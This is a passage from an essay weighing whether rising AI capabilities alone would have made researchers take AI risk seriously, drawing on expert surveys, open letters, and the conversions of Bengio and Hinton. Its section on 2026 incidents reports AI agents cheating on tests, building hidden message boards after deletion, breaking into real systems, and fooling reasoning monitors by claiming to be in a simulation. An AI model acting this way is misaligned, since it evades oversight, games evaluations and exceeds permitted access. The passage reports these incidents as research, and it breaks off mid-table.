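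Nobody founded an organization to work on AI risk in the 35 years between Good's paper and Yudkowsky's institute, which is some evidence that the early rate was low. At a rate of 0.05 a year, a gap that long has a 17% chance. At 0.10, the chance is only 3%. Anyone who assumes a high rate after 2000 therefore has to argue that conditions had changed. To some extent they had, because the internet made it much easier for people with unusual interests to find one another.

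The rate probably also rose as AI improved. If it was 0.02 until the end of 2012, when deep learning had just begun to succeed, and 0.15 for the next ten years, the chance of a substitute before 2023 rises to 82%, but the expected delay grows to 14.9 years. Somebody like Russell would very likely have taken up the work before ChatGPT, but probably not until after 2012.

The model also requires only one substitute. The founders supplied theory, organization and money, and Joy's example suggests that a person can have several of the right qualities and still not do the work. If each of the three jobs needed its own substitute, arriving independently at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of having all three before 2023 would be 30%, and the expected wait for the last of them 20.6 years. These figures are too pessimistic because the jobs aren't independent. Yudkowsky's essays attracted Tallinn's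 money, and a different writer might have attracted a different donor.

Early rates between 0.02 and 0.10 seem most plausible, which means a delay of roughly 9 to 18 years if all three founders are missing. Removing only one would have mattered less. Tallinn was probably the easiest to replace, since Thiel was already giving money and a community with a clear case could look for other donors. Russell might have written an equivalent of Bostrom's book a few years later. Yudkowsky was probably the hardest to replace, at least before 2010, because so many of the people who could have continued without him had come to the problem through his writing.

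## Would more capable AI have forced recognition by itself?

The delay estimates assume that ChatGPT would have given many people a reason to work on AI risk even if nobody had written about it before. But even as AI improves, someone has to notice something about it and conclude that people could lose control of it. They could also conclude that a product needs repair or that some jobs will disappear.

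### From better machines to worry about control

Researchers might notice how fast AI is progressing. If a machine does in 2022 what they had expected in 2035, they will probably expect human-level AI sooner too. The earlier date matters a great deal to people who already think such AI would be dangerous, because the problem now falls within their own lifetimes. People who expect a useful tool will welcome the earlier date or worry about employment. An earlier date can therefore make existing worry about control more urgent, but it gives other people little reason to start worrying about control.

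Conversation makes people wonder about a machine's mind. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. People confided in it, which disturbed Weizenbaum, and he later warned against trusting computers with decisions that need human judgment. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and people argued mostly about whether it had feelings. Neither episode made many people worry about losing control. Talking machines probably matter more because it is harder to dismiss human-level AI as too distant to think about when a machine can discuss the question with you.

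Products that don't follow instructions cost their makers money, so companies will try to fix them even without a theory of AI risk. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimize dust. It might throw away valuables because they are dusty, or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy it, so its maker has to find a better way to specify its goal, which is a small version of the alignment problem.

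But a company can stop fixing a product once customers stop complaining, and customers can't complain about an assistant that behaves well whenever anyone checks. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him, and it threatened other users. Microsoft responded as a company would to any faulty product, by limiting the length of conversations. People on LessWrong discussed the same conversations as evidence of misalignment.

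AI accidents affect people who never use the product, but many kinds would lead only to better testing. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If faulty software blacked out a city, most people would want more reliable software. They would be more likely to worry about controlling AI if an AI system broke into a company that nobody had told it to attack.

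### The decade before ChatGPT

Deep learning improved quickly in the ten years before ChatGPT. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and by 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write passable essays. If growing capabilities were enough to cause concern, the people who produced them should have been among the first to worry, but most of the field's leaders gave the danger little attention.

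David Krueger, who wrote *Diary of a Doomer* and now teaches at the University of Montreal, joined the field during those years to take part in the deep learning revolution. He thinks pride and timing explain some of the leaders' reaction. Deep learning had long been the underdog, and they were reluctant to consider that its success might be bad news. The other researchers he met were mostly polite but uninterested. Some saw talk of extinction as a distraction from more pressing problems, and he thinks this view led to the lasting split between people who work on AI catastrophe and people who work on AI's present harms.

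Krueger was trying to persuade these people, so he may remember the frustrating conversations best. But Müller and Bostrom (2016) described much the same situation at the time. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that they polled experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people were worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

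Someone who thinks more capable AI would have been enough can reply that these were the wrong capabilities. AlphaGo could only choose moves on a board, so it gave people little reason to fear it would do anything else. The reply is fair, but it limits the claim to machines that can converse or act in the world. GPT-3 could already hold a conversation of sorts in 2020, and it seems to have alarmed mainly people who knew the arguments about AI risk.

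The early community may also have presented its case badly. In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Some of their indifference before ChatGPT may therefore have been a reaction to philosophers and bloggers, and might not have arisen without those writers.

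### What AI researchers told surveys

Researchers' private opinions changed more than their public behavior suggested. AI Impacts, a research group with close ties to the early community, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, from May and June 2016. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) covers the second, which closed almost four months before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from autumn 2023.

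All three surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. They also presented a short argument by Stuart Russell and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. The argument combines instrumental convergence with a warning like Wiener's about machines that do exactly what people ask.

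| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same chance (mean) | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Called Russell's problem very important or among the field's most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
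| Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the expected date of human-level AI moved by only one year, but the share of researchers who thought it more valuable to work on the problem in Russell's argument than on other problems in AI rose from 8% to 27%. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date moved 13 years closer, while researchers' answers about danger stayed about the same or showed slightly less concern. If nearer dates made researchers worry, we would expect concern to have risen more in the second period than in the first.

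People answering the question about extremely bad outcomes had to assume that human-level AI would arrive at some point, so expecting it sooner gave them no strong reason to change their answer. But some respondents estimated, without that assumption, how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a modest change. Still, during ChatGPT's first year, the average researcher's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive seems to have changed much more than their estimate of the risk.

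The rise between 2016 and 2022 has at least two possible causes. Language models had become far better, and the early community had spent those years funding technical research and organizing workshops. The surveys can't show how much each contributed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of researchers polled in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, already wanted AI safety to have higher priority. That suggests fluent language models weren't necessary for researchers to take safety seriously. However, the question covered safety "broadly defined", and even AI Impacts counted work on making algorithms easier to interpret. A researcher could want more of that work without fearing a catastrophe.

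The probabilities deserve little trust. After newspapers reported the 5% figure in January 2024, Scientific American published a critical article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Changes between years are more informative because the wording of the survey questions stayed nearly the same.

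Even so, 48% of respondents in the summer of 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, though a quarter gave it no chance. Few AI researchers were saying anything like this in public. Part of the change in 2023 may therefore have been researchers starting to talk publicly about a possibility they already took seriously, or would at least admit to when asked. The early community had asked the question, and the 2017 paper on the first survey thanks Nick Bostrom for inspiring the work and the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy for supporting it.

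Later surveys are less useful for following the change. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". Field's survey drew 111 responses from 1,090 invitations. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Many experts evidently accept that the danger deserves attention without relying on the early community's theory.

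Field also found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have worried people, or people who were already worried may have sought them out. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through an AI safety fellowship, which would strengthen the link between knowledge and concern in either case.

The median expert in the 2026 forecasting survey gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. So experts thought more capable AI would be more dangerous, but this was after years in which they could absorb the arguments for that view.

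### Rogue agents in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a test of what happens when AI systems visibly do things that nobody wanted. A second case followed the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months exchanging tips for cheating on tests, making more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned programming wiki. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security exercises. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents made a message board inside the company's own software and built another after OpenAI deleted it.

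People can find the Hugging Face break-in alarming without having read Bostrom. After it, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one promised hearings if the Democrats won the House. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the break-in as a shock that changed how researchers and executives understood safety. Even if the early AI risk community had never existed, journalists would have known the idea of rogue AI from films and could have written about it.

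But they would first have had to learn what had happened, and an incident can look like a mere nuisance, as the one on the wiki shows. Its moderators noticed the strange pages and started deleting them in June. The story came out only in September, after the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, studied the edits and Reuters reported on them. According to Fortune (2026), agents had also left close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded some of their queries. Once people knew what to look for, they found such traces quickly. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites.

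Anthropic changed its description of the same incidents after further research. In July the company searched the records of its security tests and disclosed three of the four incidents. It called them closer to operational failures, because a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet and the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to stop one model, Claude Mythos 5, unless it was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and called the behavior misaligned.

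Anthropic could have corrected the setup in July and stopped there. It went on to ask why the models behaved as they did, in good part because of the early community, which had shaped the company's founders and much of its research. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, examined the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. Both organizations also grew out of the early community. METR took 24 incidents from public documents for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

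None of this proves that other people would have missed the incidents. This may be a case of preemption, in which others would have found them if someone had not found them first. Hugging Face had strong reason to investigate a break-in, and ordinary security experts could have traced it to OpenAI, though they might well have described it differently. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that the companies' own reports put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and impossible tasks.

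Without the early community, the incidents would probably still have caused public alarm about AI agents, and perhaps led to laws to restrain them. A technical explanation in terms of the models' goals would probably have taken longer, since fewer people would have been looking for one.

### China as a partial test

Chinese researchers might show how people respond to AI capabilities without the early community's influence, because most of them worked in another language and far from effective altruism. In the 2016 survey, respondents with first degrees from China expected human-level AI in 28 years, while those with first degrees from the United States expected it in 76. If expecting AI soon were enough to cause alarm, Chinese researchers should have been the first to warn about it. There is no sign that they were, though many of those respondents were working abroad and the survey didn't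 publish their views on risk separately.

China was never fully separate either. Russell's 2013 panel took place in Beijing, and a Chinese translation of *Superintelligence* appeared in 2015. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued that serious scientists should not try to build AI with a mind of its own. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its partners issued the Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence. In 2021 the prominent computer scientists Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun co-authored an article on the dangers of artificial general intelligence and how to counter them. So several well-placed Chinese scientists took up the subject before ChatGPT, but after Bostrom's book appeared in Chinese.

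Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. In June, the Beijing Academy's annual conference included sessions on AI safety, and Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the conference. In October, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao co-wrote a paper on extreme risks from AI with Zhang, Hinton, Bengio and Russell. That month, Chinese and Western scientists also began a series of private meetings on the subject.

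ChatGPT probably explains why so much happened in one year. Contact with Western scientists explains much of the form it took, since the Chinese scientists signed the same statements and used the same terms. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which researchers from China and the West wrote together, acknowledges that experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is.

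None of these scientists clearly became worried about AI without encountering the Western arguments. The Chinese case is therefore evidence that better AI made people receptive to a warning, but not that they would have arrived at the warning themselves.

### Would everyone have treated the failures as routine?

An AI industry could deal with one failure after another without generalizing from them. A security team revokes the stolen passwords, a wiki moderator deletes the pages, and a product manager shortens the conversations. Each response is reasonable, but working out what the failures have in common may be nobody's job unless someone pays for it. Before ChatGPT, the early community supplied much of the money for such work.

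More capable systems may also fail less visibly. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for dangerous behavior and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its Astra model can reveal about misbehavior. The argument that capabilities force recognition assumes that people will see the danger grow, and these findings give some reason to doubt that assumption.

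The researcher Stefan Schubert has argued that people are too quick to expect this kind of blindness. When we predict disasters, we underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them, a mistake he calls "sleepwalk bias". Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution, and forecasters of resource shortages made a similar mistake. Schubert thinks it is easier to extend a trend than to imagine how people will respond to it, and that people confuse warnings about what will happen if nobody acts with predictions about what will happen.

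His argument is a useful correction to imagined histories that remove the early advocates but have everyone else carry on as before, even while AI agents break into companies. Some effective altruists have argued similarly when deciding where to put their own effort. They say nobody needs to work today on the safety of spacecraft that will be built decades from now, because the engineers who build them will have every reason to make them safe. They concede that AI risk is more urgent, but say it too would eventually have received attention without their movement.

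Schubert doesn't claim that people never sleepwalk into disaster, and his critics point to collapsed fisheries and climate change. One of his examples is the Year 2000 problem, in which old software stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, but programmers had warned them what would happen if they didn't. Examples like this are good evidence that people respond to warnings, but much weaker evidence that they would respond if nobody had worked out the warning in advance.

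The comparison with spacecraft holds only if failures are visible and small enough to survive. So far AI has produced such failures, and in 2026 people responded to them. Krueger, whom Nolan interviewed about the incidents, worries that people keep putting off the problem and that the next incident will involve a smarter system.

The case that more capable AI would have forced recognition by itself is therefore much stronger for 2026 than for 2023. By September 2026 agents had broken into real companies, which would very likely have caused widespread worry about control even without an early community. At the end of 2023 the public had mainly seen chatbots, which made mistakes and sometimes behaved strangely. But a year of chatbots had hardly changed the average AI researcher's estimate of the danger.

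## What does the arrival of newcomers in 2023 show?

Until 2023, people who wanted to work on AI risk usually found themselves among effective altruists or readers of LessWrong. That changed within about three months of OpenAI releasing GPT-4 in March. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three leading figures in deep learning, warned publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. The British government announced its AI safety summit, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the world should take the scientists' warnings seriously.

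People who think more capable AI was enough to make the risk recognized often cite the newcomers. These are people who took up AI risk publicly in 2023 or later and had not belonged to the early community. If they reached the same conclusion by looking at the AI systems themselves, the risk might have been recognized without Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

But this inference holds only if the outsiders hadn't already heard the argument. A professor could ignore LessWrong for a decade and still have read Bostrom's book, or have supervised a student who had. If that professor's mind changed in 2023, it wouldn't show whether seeing the new AI systems would have been enough without the earlier argument. This kind of exposure is much harder to trace than membership in the early community, which is easy to check.

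### The two letters

In March more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). Later that spring the letter had over 27,000 signatures, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. It warned of propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control, so people could sign it for different reasons. The May statement was a single sentence about extinction, and more than 350 people had signed it when it came out.

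Many of the signers had no obvious ties to the early community. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. It also names the cryptographer Martin Hellman and a former president of Estonia, along with professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Joseph Sifakis, who won a Turing Award for methods of checking that computer systems work correctly. Executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed, but no leaders signed from Meta, where Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist.

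The organizers were not newcomers. The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark had helped found, published the March letter. The Center for AI Safety, funded in part by Open Philanthropy, hosted the May statement. David Krueger, who wrote *Diary of a Doomer*, initiated it, as he later told a Canadian parliamentary committee. He had entered the field in 2013 largely because he feared human extinction, and as far as he knows, only one person had entered it for that reason before him. The organizers announced the statement on LessWrong in *Statement on AI Extinction*, where they said they hoped it would make the subject easier to discuss in public.

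They also recruited signers. In late May a retired AI researcher in Mexico received an email from Tegmark with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic). Brownell (2023) recounts this in *Doom Inc* and describes the open letters as part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to influence policymakers and the public.

An invitation doesn't make a signature insincere. It does mean that 350 signatures aren't 350 separate discoveries, because people who see Hinton's name on a statement have a new reason to sign it. Statisticians have a formula for opinions that tend to go together. If *n* people's opinions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent opinions:

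n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between their opinions is 0.1, 350 people provide about as much evidence as 10 independent people. Nobody has measured the correlation among the signers, but even a weak one greatly reduces how much evidence their number provides.

Signatures are also a poor guide to what people believed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May statement, but he explains in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. He took the statement to mean that AI deserves serious attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do. Hinton, who feared extinction, refused to sign the March letter because he thought a pause was completely unrealistic.

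Some signers may not have changed their minds in 2023. Krueger told the committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The AI Impacts survey of 2022 had already found many researchers privately worried, and a statement signed by Hinton and Bengio made it much safer for them to say so. For these signers, the better machines may have mattered mainly because a few famous people changed their minds in response to them.

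Another letter from that spring gives some idea of what the field might have published on its own. Several leaders of the main professional association for AI researchers signed it, and Brown describes it as a call for collaboration on the promise and risks of AI. It was much milder than a demand for a pause or a warning of extinction. This suggests that the field would still have produced letters without the early community's organizations, though perhaps not ones that made extinction front-page news. The comparison is imperfect, because the association's leaders could leave the stronger warnings to others.

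### Officials, journalists and new organizations

The officials who took up AI risk in 2023 mostly relied on the scientists. Guterres described the experts' comparison of AI risk with nuclear war and said the world should take it seriously, but he didn't claim to have reached that view by using a chatbot. Governments usually rely on experts to assess technical dangers, so it would be odd to count their response as independent confirmation.

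Journalists spread the warnings. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported the May statement in the New York Times the day it appeared. Garrison Lovely interviewed more than three dozen people for a cover story on AI and human survival in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, whose readers had little in common with the investors who first funded work on the problem. Such coverage brought in people the early community had never reached, but it also exposed them to the argument. After the middle of 2023, almost every AI researcher had heard it.

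By then some effective altruists were worrying that others would take up AI risk without them. Governments could pass laws and fund research, and prominent academics had credibility that the community lacked. The organizations founded after ChatGPT show where the newcomers made the most difference.

About 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, some 300 on technical research and 100 on policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. These figures are rough and leave out many academics who study the same problems outside safety organizations. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of technical organizations grew by about 24% a year and their staff by about 21%. Growth was slow for most of the 2010s and picked up around 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

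The founding dates of the groups in these counts tell a similar story:

| Kind of organization | Founded in 2021 or 2022 | Founded in 2023 or 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 23 | 25 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 6 | 18 |

People founded almost as many technical groups in the two years before 2023 as in the two years after. Researchers in the early community and their funders were already expanding the technical field, and ChatGPT brought no obvious jump in new technical groups. But policy and advocacy groups tripled. By 2025 the largest technical team in the counts was at the British government's AI Security Institute and the largest policy or advocacy team was the European Union's AI Office, neither of which existed before 2023.

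Despite the rise around 2023, a straight line fits the growth in the number of non-technical organizations from 2010 to 2025 quite well. A line can fit sixteen years of data well even if growth sped up near the end. The speed-up may also look larger than it was, because a list compiled later can easily miss groups that closed early. The counts are consistent with a large influx into policy, but they don't show newcomers creating the field from nothing.

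### Bengio's ten years of exposure

Bengio heard the argument many times before it changed his mind. He told Lovely in the interview *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* that he first encountered it around 2013. At a conference in Montreal in 2014, someone who had read Yudkowsky's essays asked him about the danger of an unfriendly AI. The questioner remembers Bengio jokingly asking him if he was a journalist, then saying that AI was still very far from raising such concerns.

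After newspapers covered *Superintelligence*, Bengio went on Canadian radio to downplay the danger. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, he sent the interview to his research group along with an article criticizing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger, then one of his master's students, replied that he mostly agreed with the alarmists. Krueger quoted a passage from the institute's research agenda about why a system with a task to finish might resist being switched off, and a line from a paper on the same problem by Yudkowsky's institute. The discussion had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

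Bengio thought that people who worried about such things read too much science fiction. Krueger also remembers him arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Krueger went on to do a doctorate in the same laboratory. Bengio changed his mind about eight years after their talks, and people who knew of the talks have given Krueger much of the credit. But Bengio told Lovely that he hadn't paid much attention to Krueger's concerns.

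In 2019 Bengio read an advance copy of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines with fixed goals are dangerous. Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but still believed that AI research was basically good for science and society. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so it seemed too early to design safeguards for it. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he continued his own research.

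When ChatGPT came out, Bengio immediately looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two he became more impressed. He had not expected a machine to master language so soon. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. Its makers had probably achieved this mainly with more computing power and data. Bengio also had a new method of his own that he thought might close the remaining gap. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

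During the winter and spring he began to worry about what malicious people could do with such systems and how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He signed the March letter. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio's conclusion therefore rested on two beliefs: that human-level AI might come soon, and that nobody knew how to make it safe. He came to the first because of the machines, while the second began with Russell's book. Bengio told Lovely that five or ten years earlier he might have said that people would just build intelligent machines that did what people wanted. He said that once he changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, reaching his conclusion was like adding one and one. He also thought people have to read about the subject before the risks make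 sense to them.

That is good evidence that Bengio needed a written argument, but it didn't have to come from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Russell would probably have become an advocate without them, though the early community still contributed to his book. It discusses arguments by Omohundro and Bostrom, and Open Philanthropy had helped pay for his research center at Berkeley.

Bengio gave more than one reason for his alarm, and fear of deliberate misuse might have been enough even if Russell had never written the book. He told Lovely that some people want machines that are smarter than humans and have interests of their own, and that such people could cause a disaster on purpose. Anyone who has followed the spread of dangerous weapons can understand that argument without the theory of alignment.

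His account may simplify what happened, since he wrote it after changing his mind and was trying to explain why intelligent colleagues still disagreed with him. But he had little reason to exaggerate how long he had ignored the warnings. He admits that he ignored the risk, and he thinks researchers avoid the subject partly because it is painful to believe that their life's work might do great harm. The improvement in AI changed his forecast and also made the comfortable view harder to keep.

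### Hinton's missing date

Hinton had been pessimistic about controlling AI for at least eight years before he raised the alarm. In 2015 he and Bostrom spoke at a conference at the Royal Society in London, and Khatchadourian overheard them talking afterward. Hinton said he didn't expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070". He thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research in that case, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

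Hinton was 67, and 2070 was 55 years away. Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton's view of control changed much less by 2023 than his view of the date. In an interview for PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he gave several reasons for revising the date. A year or two earlier he had tried Google's language model PaLM, and it could explain why jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. Chatbots also seemed to know thousands of times more than any person, although they had about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. He took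 this as a sign that they had a better way of learning.

The last reason was that copies of a model can share knowledge much faster than people can. Thousands of copies can run on different computers and learn from different data. Because the copies are identical, each can pass on what it has learned by sharing the strengths of its connections. Hinton put the rate at trillions of bits a second. People have to use sentences, which carry perhaps hundreds of bits a second. Hinton had spent about fifty years assuming that computers would improve by becoming more like brains, and he now suspected that they already learned in a better way.

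Hinton's change of view came from his own expertise and from a Google model that few outsiders had used, not from the early community. According to TIME, by the summer of 2023 he expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks within 5 to 20 years, which moved his earliest date from 2070 to 2028.

It is harder to say where Hinton's pessimism about control came from. Anyone could think of the idea that clever things dominate less clever ones. But Bostrom often made the same point by comparing humans with gorillas, and by 2015 newspapers had been discussing his book for a year. If Hinton had expressed this pessimism before 2014, that would be better evidence that he reached it independently. In May 2023 he also argued that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon see that more control helps with almost any goal. This is instrumental convergence, which he could have picked up from others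 or worked out for himself.

Hinton didn't think of himself as following the philosophers. He told PBS that people shouldn't leave the problem of controlling AI to philosophers' speculation, because programmers learn from small experiments how little they understood. He wanted the companies that build AI to do most of the work of learning how to control it.

Hinton's case is stronger evidence than Bengio's that AI capabilities were enough to make people recognize the risk. If the early community had never existed, Hinton would still have used PaLM and thought about how digital minds share what they learn, and he could easily have developed the same doubts about control. A 70% chance that he would have spoken out by the end of 2023 seems reasonable, compared with perhaps 50% for Bengio.

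Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their agreement is better evidence than if they had persuaded each other, but they had read the same newspapers and could have met the same arguments. They also didn't stay independent for long, as Bengio soon cited a talk on the advantages of digital minds that Hinton gave in Cambridge that May.

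LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had heard the same arguments and seen the same chatbots, but in December 2023 he still put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. So knowing the arguments and seeing capable machines didn't guarantee alarm, even in someone with almost the same training.

Bengio had heard the case for AI risk for ten years with little effect, and he changed his mind within months of using ChatGPT. We would see the same sequence if he had needed both the argument and the chatbot, so these histories do not show that the early warnings failed. When an outcome needs two things, whichever arrives last looks like the cause. If capable chatbots had come first and the argument ten years later, people might now credit the argument.

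### Exposure among ordinary researchers

Famous converts are few and unusual, so it helps to look at ordinary researchers too. Of the 111 AI experts who answered Field's survey, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

The link Field found between knowing ideas from AI safety and being concerned shows up in particular beliefs. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Of those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

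The relationship was fairly weak, however. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% (the correlation squared) of the variation in that opinion.

However, 51% of all the experts expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about the theory, so at least 14% expected what it predicts while knowing at most its name. They could have picked up the idea from a newspaper or a film, but they evidently didn't need to know the theory in detail.

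Field also ran a small experiment to see whether reading warnings about AI made experts more concerned. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects very capable AI within a few years. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Afterward the experts were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages differed little in their effects.

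This fits Bengio's experience of reading Russell and carrying on as before. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for five minutes of reading. The experiment also couldn't remove the effect of what people had read over the previous decade.

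Timing seems to matter to ordinary researchers as well. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers mostly rejected this, averaging 1.86 on a five-point scale of agreement, while academics averaged 3.18. Bengio gave the same reason for his calm before 2023, and Hinton's earlier estimate of 2070 also made the risk seem distant. As AI improves, that reason can weaken even if no one argues against it.

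### How far the newcomers should move the odds

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that capable AI was enough to bring the newcomers in or that the early community was also needed. The numbers that follow only illustrate the reasoning.

Both claims predict that newcomers would arrive in 2023, because the capable machines and the early community were both there. Let the chance of a large influx be 0.8 if capabilities were enough and 0.6 if the community was needed too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that capabilities were enough is then:

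0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

The arrival of newcomers raises the probability that recognition was inevitable only from 50% to 57%. The result would be 73% if we assumed that an influx had a 0.3 chance of happening, instead of 0.6, if the community was needed. That lower figure is hard to defend, because in 2023 the community had already published its arguments and had experienced organizers ready to collect signatures.

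People who had never met the argument would be much better evidence. If they turned out to be just as concerned as everyone else, that would be quite likely if capabilities were enough, say 0.6, and very surprising if the community was needed, say 0.1. Starting again from even odds, the probability that capabilities were enough would rise to 86%. If they were clearly less concerned, it would fall:

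| Finding | Chance if capabilities were enough | Chance if the community was also needed | Probability that capabilities were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
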